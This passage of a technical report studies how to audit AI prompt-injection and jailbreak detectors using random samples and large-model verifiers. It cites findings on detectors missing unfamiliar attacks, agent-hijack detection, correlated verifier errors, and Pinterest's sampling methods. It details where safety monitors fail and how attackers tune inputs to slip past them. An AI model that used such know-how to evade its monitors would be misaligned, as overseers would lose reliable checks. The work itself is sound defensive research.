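Unlike ModernBERT's failure on traversal, this one is easy to notice without an audit sample, because the specialist begins to flag three quarters of harmless traffic. Unfamiliar material can also make a similar detector miss more attacks. A detector that reads the text of each step, trained without any banking sessions, had a recall of 35% on banking, compared with about 80% on familiar material.

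In the hardest test, detectors trained on AgentDrift were run on AgentDojo. Every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as random guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. A detector based on word counts, which had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, flagged nothing. It had learned quirks of the training data, such as the string "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless records and 5% of attacked ones.

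A large model prompted to judge whether each action served the user's request reached 0.93 on AgentDojo, without having been trained on either collection. At a 2% attack rate, most of its alerts would still be false. Meta released the prompt and had also evaluated it on AgentDojo, so 0.93 may be somewhat too high.

A detector can be confidently wrong even when its training and test data come from the same collection. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on AgentDrift and tested it on tasks absent from the training data. It caught 763 of 775 hijacks. Of the 12 it missed, it gave 11 a hijack probability below 0.12 and 9 a probability below 0.01. Escalating every record above 0.05 would have recovered three of them.

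Some of the misses may be errors in the data. In nine of the twelve, the step that supposedly carried the injection contained no readable instruction. However, the detector's probabilities were equally extreme for its false alarms, with 12 of 14 above 0.99, so they are little help in choosing which decisions to recheck.

### Detectors over months of change

Holding out an attack family from training produces an abrupt change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies gradual change, using a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

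Weekly retraining nearly removed the loss. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining needed no new human labels, because each week's detector labelled the next week's data, and retraining on human labels gave the same result. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. It also needed a good initial detector. With one week of initial human labels instead of a month, and a looser threshold, the self-labelled detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, while one that kept receiving human labels missed 0.2%.

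To save computing time, the researchers tried retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, about the same as with no retraining. An operator who retrains only on escalated items makes a similar selection, although the verifier's labels should be better than the specialist's own.

Even the retrained detector did badly on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the collection, and it caught 10% of the successful attempts of one type and 14% of the other. A separate monitor ignores a suspicious text's wording and tests whether the text makes a model answer other harmful questions. It caught 51% and 79% respectively, but was less accurate than the retrained detector on the familiar jailbreaks.

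An audit sample can detect this kind of gradual decline. If the marketplace's specialist went from missing 0.2% of 1,000 daily attacks to missing 5.5%, a month of 1% samples would contain about 16 missed attacks instead of zero or one. The real decline may have had a different shape, because the researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 published texts, according to each text's popularity on a given day. Much of the drift therefore reflects users moving between known jailbreaks.

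*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) compares how a large and a small specialist cope with change over a year of traffic from the Czech national research network. The classifiers name the web service behind an encrypted connection. The unfamiliar items were connections to 19 services absent from training, not attacks. The small classifier, the *student*, has 101,000 parameters and learned to imitate the large one, the *teacher*, a group of five networks 112 times its size.

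The teacher was clearly better than the student at naming known services but hardly better at noticing unknown ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known connections, the teacher accepted 63% of unknown ones and the student accepted 67%. In the longest series, the teacher's AUROC for spotting unknown services fell from 0.869 to 0.784 over 35 weeks, and the student's fell from 0.854 to 0.793. Before seeing the results, Abbasi had predicted that the teacher's lead would grow with time, but it shrank.

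The comparison depends on how one scores unfamiliarity. With a score based on the networks' internal features instead of their outputs, the teacher beat a small network trained without it by 0.073. Some students gained that advantage from the teacher, but a small network trained with slightly softened labels and no teacher gained even more. An operator who reads only a model's outputs should not expect much from a verifier that is just a larger version of the specialist trained on the same data.

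### Where a random sample would help

None of these experiments included an audit sample, but their results show where one would help. Escalation finds more attacks than a random sample of the same size if it selects a larger share of the attacks than of the harmless items.

| Specialist | Unfamiliar items | Share of harmless or known items selected | Share of unfamiliar items selected |
|---|---|---|---|
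| Jev | Path traversal | 5% | 99% |
| ModernBERT (10 runs) | Path traversal | 5% | 50% to 81% |
| Traffic student | Unknown services | 5% | 33% |
| Character sequences | Path traversal | 5% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Hijacks in AgentDojo | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| Word counts | Hijacks in AgentDojo | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, escalation is much better than chance. If an attacker sent the marketplace 50 varied requests, even the worst ModernBERT run would escalate about 25 of them, and the verifier would hardly need a random sample to discover the campaign. The character-sequence model is worse than chance. It would escalate at least one of the 50 requests 64% of the time, whereas a random 5% of traffic would include at least one 92% of the time. The logistic regression is no better than examining a random 22% of all sessions. With the word-count detector, only a random sample would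 find any of the attacks.

An operator can't know in advance which row applies to its specialist and the next new attack. That is the main argument for keeping some random checks alongside escalation, even if the specialist has done well in tests.

The argument is stronger when an attacker sends copies of a request, since the specialist will usually escalate all of them or none. If the specialist passes half of the distinct requests in a family, there is a 50% chance that it will escalate none of 50 copies of a randomly chosen one. A 1% sample raises the chance that at least one copy reaches the verifier from 50% to 70%.

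Attacks make up a far larger share of the test sets than of real traffic, so a sample of real traffic would contain fewer of them. Kisielewicz and colleagues projected their results onto a service with ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 are attacks from the missing traversal family. Under a stricter routing rule, ModernBERT closed 6,509 of the attacks without review and Jev closed 248. A 1% sample would contain about 65 of the attacks ModernBERT closed and two or three of those Jev closed. It would also produce roughly 100 false alarms if the verifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. But 10,000 attacks a day of a single new kind is an enormous campaign. If there were only 50, ModernBERT would close about 33 of them at the same rate, and the sample would have only a 28% chance of including at least one.

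Another limitation of held-out families is that researchers can only hold out attacks that somebody has already found, named and collected, and these may be easier to recognise than undiscovered ones. Kisielewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Log4Shell attacks against a public set of firewall rules from June 2021, six months before Log4Shell became known. The rules blocked every attack placed in a request's ordinary values, because a general rule about shell commands happened to match. They blocked only 2% of the same attacks in the request's headers, which that rule doesn't cover.

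The shares in the table don't account for attackers who tune their requests against a particular specialist. Such attackers can get a substantial minority of unfamiliar attacks past even the best models in these tests.

Random selection does little to catch attacks that look like normal use. Among the recent exploits, Jev and Clef did worst on authentication bypasses, which get into an account or an administrator's page without a valid login. Under the stricter rule, Jev closed 23% of them and Clef 47%. Such a request may be an ordinary password reset, and whether it is legitimate depends on what the application knows about the sender, so a verifier that reads only the request would have the same difficulty as the specialist.

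## Experiments on the large model as a checker

An audit reveals a missed attack only if the verifier judges the request differently from the specialist. Tests on held-out attack families measure how many unfamiliar attacks would reach the verifier, but not how it would judge them. Leong tested 20 large models as verifiers, and also measured how well a service can detect change from the specialist's scores alone.

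### Alarms based on the specialist's scores

Leong tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on four safety classifiers, two with 86 million parameters and two with 8 or 9 billion. In each run, a classifier read 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The 800 runs covered every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds.

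A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream of harmless prompts set off no alarm. The method succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With the smaller window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Every changed stream set off an alarm at some point, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the parallel stream.

That is fast for a method that needs no labels, but Leong constructed the change, switching the traffic from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step, and didn't measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. In one of the five conditions, the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in 200 of the 300 texts. The method still succeeded in 89% of those runs. The alarm evidently responds to new kinds of text, whether or not they are harmful.

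The alarm on a classifier's scores can also miss the classifier's failures. Leong streamed 22 attacks that one of the small classifiers had wrongly passed, and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Attacks that a small classifier confidently passes get the same scores as harmless messages, so they barely change the score distribution.

Leong's harmless prompts came mainly from one collection. When the stream also included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. Even the lower rates would burden a busy service. In the main experiment, 45 of the 800 parallel streams, each with 500 harmless prompts, set off an alarm. The marketplace receives a million requests a day, equal to 2,000 such streams, so the same settings would give it roughly 110 false alarms daily.

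A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the test even less sensitive to rare attacks. In Leong's simulations, new material had to make up 20% of traffic before the test detected it 80% of the time. A CUSUM chart on the scores needed only 4%, after about 930 prompts, though two runs gave conflicting results on its false alarms in mixed traffic. Attacks make up 0.1% of the marketplace's requests, well below both of these levels.

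### Large models as second opinions

Leong tested large models as a second opinion on 49 adversarial prompts that a small classifier had scored as safe. Each large model rated the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a catch. The 19 models that gave usable scores on harmless prompts caught between 49% and 96% of the adversarial prompts. GPT-4o mini was the best value. It caught 83.7%, wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and cost about three cents per 1,000 calls. GPT-5.1 caught 93.9% at nine times the price.

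When one of the better models disagreed with the specialist in this test, the specialist was usually wrong. The test favours the large models, however, because the prompts were written to fool the small classifier and not them. In ordinary use, attacks may get past a specialist because they are ambiguous, which would make them harder for any model. GPT-4o mini also caught only 63% of the same prompts in Spanish, so if the marketplace opened in Portugal, its verifier might get worse at the same time as its specialist.

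The false positive rate of 0.7% is seven times the 0.1% assumed in the running example. The verifier would flag about 70 harmless messages in a daily sample of 10,000, along with 0.84 missed attacks on average, so about one flag in 84 would be a real attack. Two of the models Leong tested flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts, but that result is still compatible with a rate of 0.37%, or 37 false alarms a day.

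In another test, Leong gave 50 harmful prompts to a pair of large models. The second model flagged only one prompt (2%) that the first had passed, because both models judged most of the prompts harmful. The first model would have blocked those prompts, so the low rate is not a failure of screening. But the result shows that the disagreement rate doesn't measure how much harmful content is arriving, because the rate is just as low when both models pass an attack.

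The text under review can also sway the verifier, as Kisielewicz and colleagues note of any model that reads what an attacker has written.

### Empty answers

A verifier can also fail to give a verdict. *Reasoning models* generate hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and both usually count towards a limit on output tokens. An operator who wants only a number might set a low limit to save money. Leong tested three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 prompts each, with a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. With 500 tokens, the same models returned valid scores for 99% or 100% of prompts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

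The service returned an empty string instead of an error message, and Leong's software gave each empty string a default score of 1.0, meaning unsafe. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an early screening test appeared to flag everything, and Leong at first suspected that their safety training was the cause. A default of "harmless" would have passed every prompt. In the marketplace, treating empty answers as "unsafe" would produce 10,000 flags in a day, which somebody would notice, but treating them as "harmless" would produce none and make the specialist's recall appear to be 100%.

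A token limit that is only slightly too low is harder to notice, because the missing answers may be concentrated among the attacks. With o3, half the answers to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that more than 99% of the harmless prompts would get a valid answer, but only 13% of the harmful ones actually got one. An operator who tested that limit on everyday messages would find nothing wrong. The harmful prompts were also longer and more complicated, so harmfulness itself may not be the cause, but the effect on the audit would be the same.

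Raising the token limit doesn't always help. In a repeat test with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten adversarial prompts. A missing answer may therefore be weak evidence of an attack, and discarding it would make the estimate of missed attacks too low.

### Errors that two models share

Even a verifier that always answers can miss the same attacks as the specialist. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim, and the same algebra applies to attacks that both models pass. Let m_s and m_v be the miss rates of the specialist and the verifier over all attacks, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that both miss is

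b = m_s × m_v + ρ × √(m_s(1 − m_s) × m_v(1 − m_v))

The first term is the overlap if the two models' misses were independent. If the specialist misses 10% of attacks and the verifier misses 5%, this is 0.5% of attacks. With the same miss rates, the overlap can reach 5%, ten times as much, if the specialist misses every attack that the verifier misses.

In the marketplace, the specialist misses 100 of 1,000 attacks a day. If a representative gold set gives the verifier a recall of 95%, the formula implies:

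| Correlation | Attacks both models miss per day | Specialist's misses the verifier can catch | Recall the audit would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 of 100 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 79 of 100 | 92% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 71 of 100 | 93% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50 of 100 | 95% |

The last column leaves out sampling error and is calculated as if people reject every false alarm. True recall is 90% in every row, and the operator can't tell from the verifier's gold-set score which row applies.

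Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open models on true-or-false claims. The average correlation between errors in the models' answers was 0.25. They also tested the usual advice to pair models from different families, using classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

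The advice may still be worth following for an audit. The models in that study made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. At the marketplace's lower miss rates, most of the overlap comes from the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would let the verifier catch 78 of the specialist's 100 misses instead of 71, if the new verifier is as accurate as the old one.

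Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to screening, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader. The specialist is normally the weaker model in an audit, so the audit would overstate its accuracy too.

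Adding more verifiers brings a rather small gain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about this task, and shared errors may be less common where the right answer is clearer, although Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

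An operator can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The marketplace could likewise ask each model whether a message is an attack and, separately, whether it is harmless. But a model that consistently mistakes an attack for a harmless message would pass this check.

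### A specialist trained on its verifier's labels

Operators often train a small screening model on examples labelled by a large one. This is a form of *distillation*, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. If the teacher later serves as the verifier, it checks a model that was trained on labels containing the teacher's own mistakes.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small safety classifiers on about 97,000 prompts labelled by Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters. They found two blind spots in the teacher's labels. It often overlooked personal information, and it marked as safe about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers corrected these labels or dropped the prompts before training.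 On separately labelled test data, the teacher caught 73.6% of harmful prompts, and two of its students caught 70.8% and 77.1%. If the teacher had labelled the test data too, the scores would have measured only agreement with the teacher.

A teacher and student can have similar miss rates without missing the same prompts. A particle-physics study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), tested for shared mistakes in models that pick out interesting sprays of particles from background events. It compared each student with an identical model trained without a teacher, and in all 30 pairings the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a background event, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Distillation also removed many other mistakes, so the students were better overall, but their remaining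 errors overlapped more with the teacher's.

Checking the training data doesn't help if the checker misses the teacher's errors. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) describes image generators that trained on a teacher's pictures after an automatic checker had approved them. The teacher sometimes drew objects floating above the surface they should rest on, and the checker approved such pictures. The more of them a generator trained on, the more often it made the same error. The same checker did no harm when the teacher rarely drew floating objects.

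In the marketplace, suppose the verifier labels 40 of the specialist's 100 daily misses as harmless. After weighting, the audit then counts only the other 60 on average and estimates recall at 94%. The operator retrains the specialist on the verifier's labels, and the specialist learns to catch all 60. True recall rises from 90% to 96%, but the audit now reports 100%, because both models label the remaining 40 attacks a day as harmless. The operator might reasonably conclude that the sample is no longer worth paying for.

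A model related to the teacher is also a doubtful checker. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges score a student model too highly when they are related to the model that generated its training data. The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers when asked, so the bias doesn't seem to require recognition. Such relationships are easy to overlook in commercial products. For example, Cloudflare built Clef on a Qwen language model, so an operator who audits Clef with another Qwen model is using a related checker.

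### False alarms in security work

Shared errors hide attacks, and false alarms take up adjudicators' time. Large models often raise many false alarms on security tasks. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 200 cases from two practice websites with deliberate security flaws. Working alone, the models found 95.4% to 100% of the real flaws but wrongly flagged 49.6% to 85.0% of the other cases.

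Sun and colleagues then gave a model the easier task of checking 91 findings from a conventional scanner. It removed 47.6% of the scanner's false alarms, and the combined system found 55% of the real flaws, or 62% with a prompt that told the model where to look for evidence. Judging findings in groups worked less well, because one verdict had to cover both real and false ones. An operator who sends the verifier one message to represent many similar ones could have the same problem.

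An escalated message is like a scanner's finding because it has already been marked as suspicious. Messages in the audit sample have no such mark, so auditing them is closer to the harder task of working without a scanner's findings.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) found that six frontier models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of harmless code samples as vulnerable. They suggest that this is because training data on security contains too many examples of flaws. The researchers work for a company whose own security model wrongly flagged 9.7%, so they had an interest in the comparison. But *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), an earlier study of how urgently known flaws need fixing, also found that every model it tested tended to overestimate the urgency.

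Together with the eBay study of prompt injection, these results give a very wide range:

| Study | Harmless material | Wrongly flagged | False alarms in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong, ten models | Ordinary prompts | Under 1.5% | Under 150 |
| Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Prompts that often resemble attacks | 13% | 1,300 |
| Dahiya and colleagues, six models | Computer code | 15% to 46% | 1,500 to 4,600 |
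| Sun and colleagues, models working alone | Cases on practice websites | 49.6% to 85.0% | 4,960 to 8,500 |

The models and prompts differ, but much of the range probably comes from the material, because harmless code and web requests can look very much like vulnerable or malicious ones. The marketplace screens everyday mail, so its rate should be nearer the top of the table, but an operator that screens technical traffic may not see such a rate. Reading 4,960 false alarms at half a minute each would take 41 hours.

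### Verifiers that change without notice

A verifier's error rates may also change after the operator has measured them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave hosted models the same questions about nested rules in March and April 2026. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%, although the prompt, test software, model name and version number were unchanged.

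That is a difference of two cases, which might be chance. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger. In March it got 7 of 68 cases wrong, and when the researchers repeated those seven cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. By April, the model offered under the same name got most of them right. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule-based alternative to such models, but they also published their test cases and software.

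Both changes were improvements, but even an improvement can mislead an audit. Suppose the marketplace's verifier catches half of the specialist's misses, and an update raises this to 80%. Confirmed misses in the daily sample then rise by 60%, from an average of 0.5 to 0.8, although the specialist and the attacks haven't changed. An operator who didn't know about the update might retrain the specialist unnecessarily. Any later Rogan–Gladen correction that used the verifier's old error rates would also be wrong.

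### Checks on the verifier

The most useful check is to plant known attacks among the messages the verifier reads, and leave them out of the estimates. This tests the token limit and the software that parses the answers as well as the model. Suppose the marketplace plants 20 attacks a day and the verifier normally catches 90% of them. An alarm set to go off when the verifier catches 14 or fewer in a day would give a false alarm about once every three months. If recall on the planted attacks fell to 50%, the alarm would go off within a day 98% of the time. The planted attacks add 20 calls to every 10,000.

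Confirmed misses from earlier audits are easy to collect as planted attacks, but the verifier has already caught every one of them, so they can show whether it has got worse but not which attacks it has missed from the start. The set also needs attacks discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, investigations of wrongful refunds or staff who try to break the system. The verifier's recall on those that the specialist also lets through is the best available estimate of the share of the specialist's misses that the audit can find.

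The software should record an empty or unreadable answer as a third outcome, separate from "attack" and "harmless". The marketplace can retry these messages with a higher limit and send any that still fail to a person. The marketplace should also track the share of missing answers separately for planted attacks, because the overall share may stay close to zero even when the large model gives no usable answer for most attacks.

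People should also label a random set of the messages the verifier has read. These labels can correct for a bias nobody has identified. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a judge that unfairly favours long answers. But a random set will seldom include an attack that both models miss, so it can't replace the planted attacks.

If the marketplace trains its specialist on machine labels, it should audit the specialist with a model from another company. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, so the marketplace should choose the auditing model by its recall on attacks the specialist is known to miss.

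## Evidence from content platforms

Social networks and advertising companies screened content by machine long before anyone screened for prompt injection, and a few have published how they check the results. Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, has described its checks in the most detail. Its problem is easier than the marketplace's in one respect, because a violating post can stay online for weeks and is still worth finding a day late, whereas an injection has usually taken effect by then.

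### How Pinterest measures what users see

Pinterest estimates *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. User reports are a poor substitute because many people don't report harmful content and some are looking for it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly with human reviewers, but an automated system has now run daily for more than a year.

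Each day, the system gives every item that anyone viewed a weight:

w = C × (s + ε)

Here C is the item's number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small constant. If two posts have 10,000 views each, one with a risk score of 0.8 has a weight of about 8,000 and one with a score of 0.02 has a weight of about 200, so the system is 40 times as likely to pick the first. New posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score. Because ε sets a minimum weight per view, the system can select even a post with a score of zero.

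To draw the sample, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are more likely to be kept, but any item can be. The method needs only one pass through the day's log, which may list tens of millions of items.

A large model then reads each sampled item together with the written policy and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. It labels more than a million items a day across all policies. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and never to remove anything.

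Next, the system divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability and calculates the share of the total that comes from violating items. Because the sampling weights are proportional to views, the views cancel out, and a violation's influence on the estimate depends almost entirely on its risk score. A violating post with a score of 0.02 counts 40 times as much as one with a score of 0.8.

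The system publishes the result with a 95% interval and uses the same sample to break it down by country, age of content and part of the site. It alerts an on-call employee when the weekly average moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. Pinterest labels 10,000 items a day in one policy area to detect weekly changes of 5%, 50,000 in a second to detect changes of 6%, and 100,000 in a third to detect changes of 6.5%.

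### From views to a specialist's errors

Pinterest's prevalence figures don't measure the miss rate of any one model, because prevalence depends on everything that affects what people see. It can fall if a classifier improves, moderators work faster, the ranking of posts changes, or people upload less violating content. One bad post with 100,000 views also raises prevalence as much as 100,000 bad posts with one view each, although the first case may involve a single classifier error.

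The marketplace could use the same procedure to get a miss rate by sampling only messages that the specialist passed. The assistant reads each message once, so every message would count as one view. An operator that cares more about costly mistakes could replace views with, for example, the value of the order. The rest of the procedure would stay the same, including the recorded probabilities, the minimum weight, the reweighting and the label checks.

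The marketplace's only risk score may come from the specialist itself, so the model under audit would influence which of its decisions the verifier checks. Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that gets worse over time, using 300,000 invented items of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, moderate decay made the intervals 27% wider and severe decay made them 63% wider, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. A failing specialist would therefore make the audit less precise when the marketplace most needs it, but would not bias it. The sample would also contain fewer violations, whose share fell from 1.9% to 0.8% in the simulation. Pinterest tracks the number of violations in the sample because the effective sample size, a standard measure of sample quality, barely changed.

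The minimum weight also gives little protection against attacks with very low scores if it is set as Pinterest advises. Pinterest recommends an ε below the lowest score it observes, and the simulation used one millionth. Any value above zero keeps the estimate unbiased, but a post with a weight that small would almost never enter the sample. An operator that wants to find these attacks needs a much higher minimum, such as the 0.5% suggested earlier for the marketplace.

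### The gain from weighting by risk

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, sampling weighted by views and risk score found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling weighted by views alone, with the same number of labels. This is good evidence that a risk score makes sampling more efficient on real traffic. But the safety models had already rated most of the additional violations as risky, so the gain is little evidence of whether the method finds kinds of violation that those models don't recognise.

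Operators might be tempted to weight even more heavily by risk. Dobi and colleagues tested this in the same simulation by raising the score to a power before multiplying it by views:

| Power of the risk score | Width of the interval, relative to power 1 | Effective sample size, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views alone) | 1.9 | 10,000 |
| 1 (used by Pinterest) | 1.0 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 800 |
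| 4 | 2.9 | about 100 |

At the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations, ten times the share at the first power, but reweighting made the estimate far less precise. A violation with a score of 0.3 counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.9 at the first power, and 81 times as much at the fourth. On most days the sample contains no low-scoring violations, so the fourth-power estimate is too low. On the few days when the sample contains one, the estimate is much too high. Pinterest recommends the smallest power that finds enough violations.

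### Checking the labels

Before Pinterest relies on a large model to measure a policy area, it compares the model's labels with the majority view of three human reviewers and with a gold set labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues draw this part with the same probabilities as the full sample, because the model may make more errors on risky or widely viewed posts, and a set chosen for convenience would hide that.

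*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses the gold set. To detect changes in the content, Pinterest tests the model on items that experts have recently added to the set. To detect faults in the software or the model, it keeps the model and prompt unchanged and tests them on an old version of the set. When a policy changes, experts relabel the existing set, so Pinterest can see which decisions the new wording reverses before it changes any model.

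Pinterest uses a small model to help choose new items for the gold set. The model estimates how much each candidate resembles the items already in the set, and Pinterest sends the least similar ones to experts. This is a sensible way to direct expert time towards unfamiliar content, since it doesn't depend on a risk score. But the candidates come from sources such as user reports and the daily samples, so the method can't help with an item until someone reports it or the random draw selects it.

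The checks matter because large models differ widely in recall. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single trained reviewer's (Claude Opus 4.6) to 4 points above it (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The prompt can affect recall just as much. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 on adult content, its recall was 13.5 points above a single reviewer's with one prompt and 10.3 points below with another. The first prompt also raised the false positive rate by 16.5 points. An unnoticed prompt edit with effects this large would shift measured prevalence by far more than the 5% changes the alerts are meant to detect.

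Pinterest normally publishes its estimates without the Rogan–Gladen correction, which it applies only once the model's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the running example, the verifier's false positive rate is nine tenths of the rate at which it flags messages, so the marketplace would always have to correct its figures. Pinterest's false positives are also less misleading, because experts usually find that they are borderline posts, while the marketplace's can be clearly harmless messages, such as a customer's complaint about a parcel.

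Large models can also check human reviewers. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model confidently disagrees with a reviewer at Google, more reviewers should judge the item and the majority should decide. They also tested a model as a filter on a real review queue, where it could decide 41.5% of the items without a person while catching 95.1% of the violations. The 4.9% it missed would be among the items it released, so only a further check of those items could find them.

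### Measuring from scores alone

Pinterest also runs hundreds of experiments on its site at once and can't afford a large labelled sample for each. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method. It divides a small model's scores into ranges and uses the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of views in each range belongs to the category of interest. Pinterest can then estimate prevalence in any experiment by counting the views in each range. In 92% of about 300 comparisons, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from the large model's labels.

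The method did less well in an experiment that removed posts with high scores. The estimated fall in prevalence was 27% using the scores and 19% using the large model's labels. For a second category, the figures were 36% and 24%. One estimate from the scores (0.87%) fell outside the interval from the labels (0.91% to 1.11%), although Xu and colleagues write that none did.

The gap probably arose because the filter acted on the same scores that the method used for measurement. Attackers who learn to avoid high scores create a similar problem, so the marketplace should use scores to extend its sample only while it keeps checking them against fresh labels.

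### PinSieve's audits of passed items

Pinterest's PinSieve is closer to the marketplace's setup because it audits the decisions of one model. Lightweight models first handle the easy cases in a search for low-quality content. A compact model then scores the remaining items, passes those below a threshold and escalates the rest to human reviewers. The system audits a random sample of the passed items and records the probability that each was selected, so Pinterest can estimate the miss rate.

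Gao and colleagues ran the compact model alongside its predecessor for three weeks before switching to it. The share of items passed without review rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, and the estimated miss rate was slightly lower. Reviewers became 25.7% more productive, costs fell by 16.2%, and results arrived the same day instead of the next. Without the audits, Pinterest could not have known whether the model passed more items because it was better or because it was less strict.

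The audit labels come from human reviewers, so PinSieve supports random audits but not the use of a large model as verifier. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Gao and colleagues checked explanations that a large model had written for labelled items, about 3.5% of the items appeared to have the wrong human label. That error rate may be tolerable among doubtful items, many of which are low in quality, but it would make the estimate useless for the marketplace's passed messages, where one in 10,000 is an attack.

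### Retraining from audits

PinSieve's audits also supply training data. Without them, the compact model would learn only from items it had escalated, and Gao and colleagues warn that this could amplify its blind spots.

For example, suppose 1,000 of the marketplace's daily messages contain a scanned receipt, and 20 of the scans hide an attack. Each day, the specialist gives all 20 attacks a low score and passes them, but escalates 30 harmless scans with unusual wording. After a month, the verifier has labelled 900 scans, all of them harmless. If the marketplace retrains the specialist on these labels, it learns that scans are safe and escalates fewer of them the next month. A 1% audit sample would contain about 6 of the month's 600 hidden attacks. These would be the only training examples that contradict the specialist's mistake, and each can count as 100 examples in training.

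Gao and colleagues tested retraining offline on six months of Pinterest's data. Each month they trained the model on 50,000 chosen items and tested it on the following month. They measured the share of low-quality items it would miss if it passed the half of all items with the lowest scores:

| Training data | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 21.69% |
| Representative random items | 17.73% |
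| Curated items | 13.29% |

The curated batches combined representative items, recent items, and items for which the model's predictions were uncertain. An automatic check rejected a batch if its share of low-quality items or its spread of scores differed too much from real traffic. When a batch failed, the system added more representative items.

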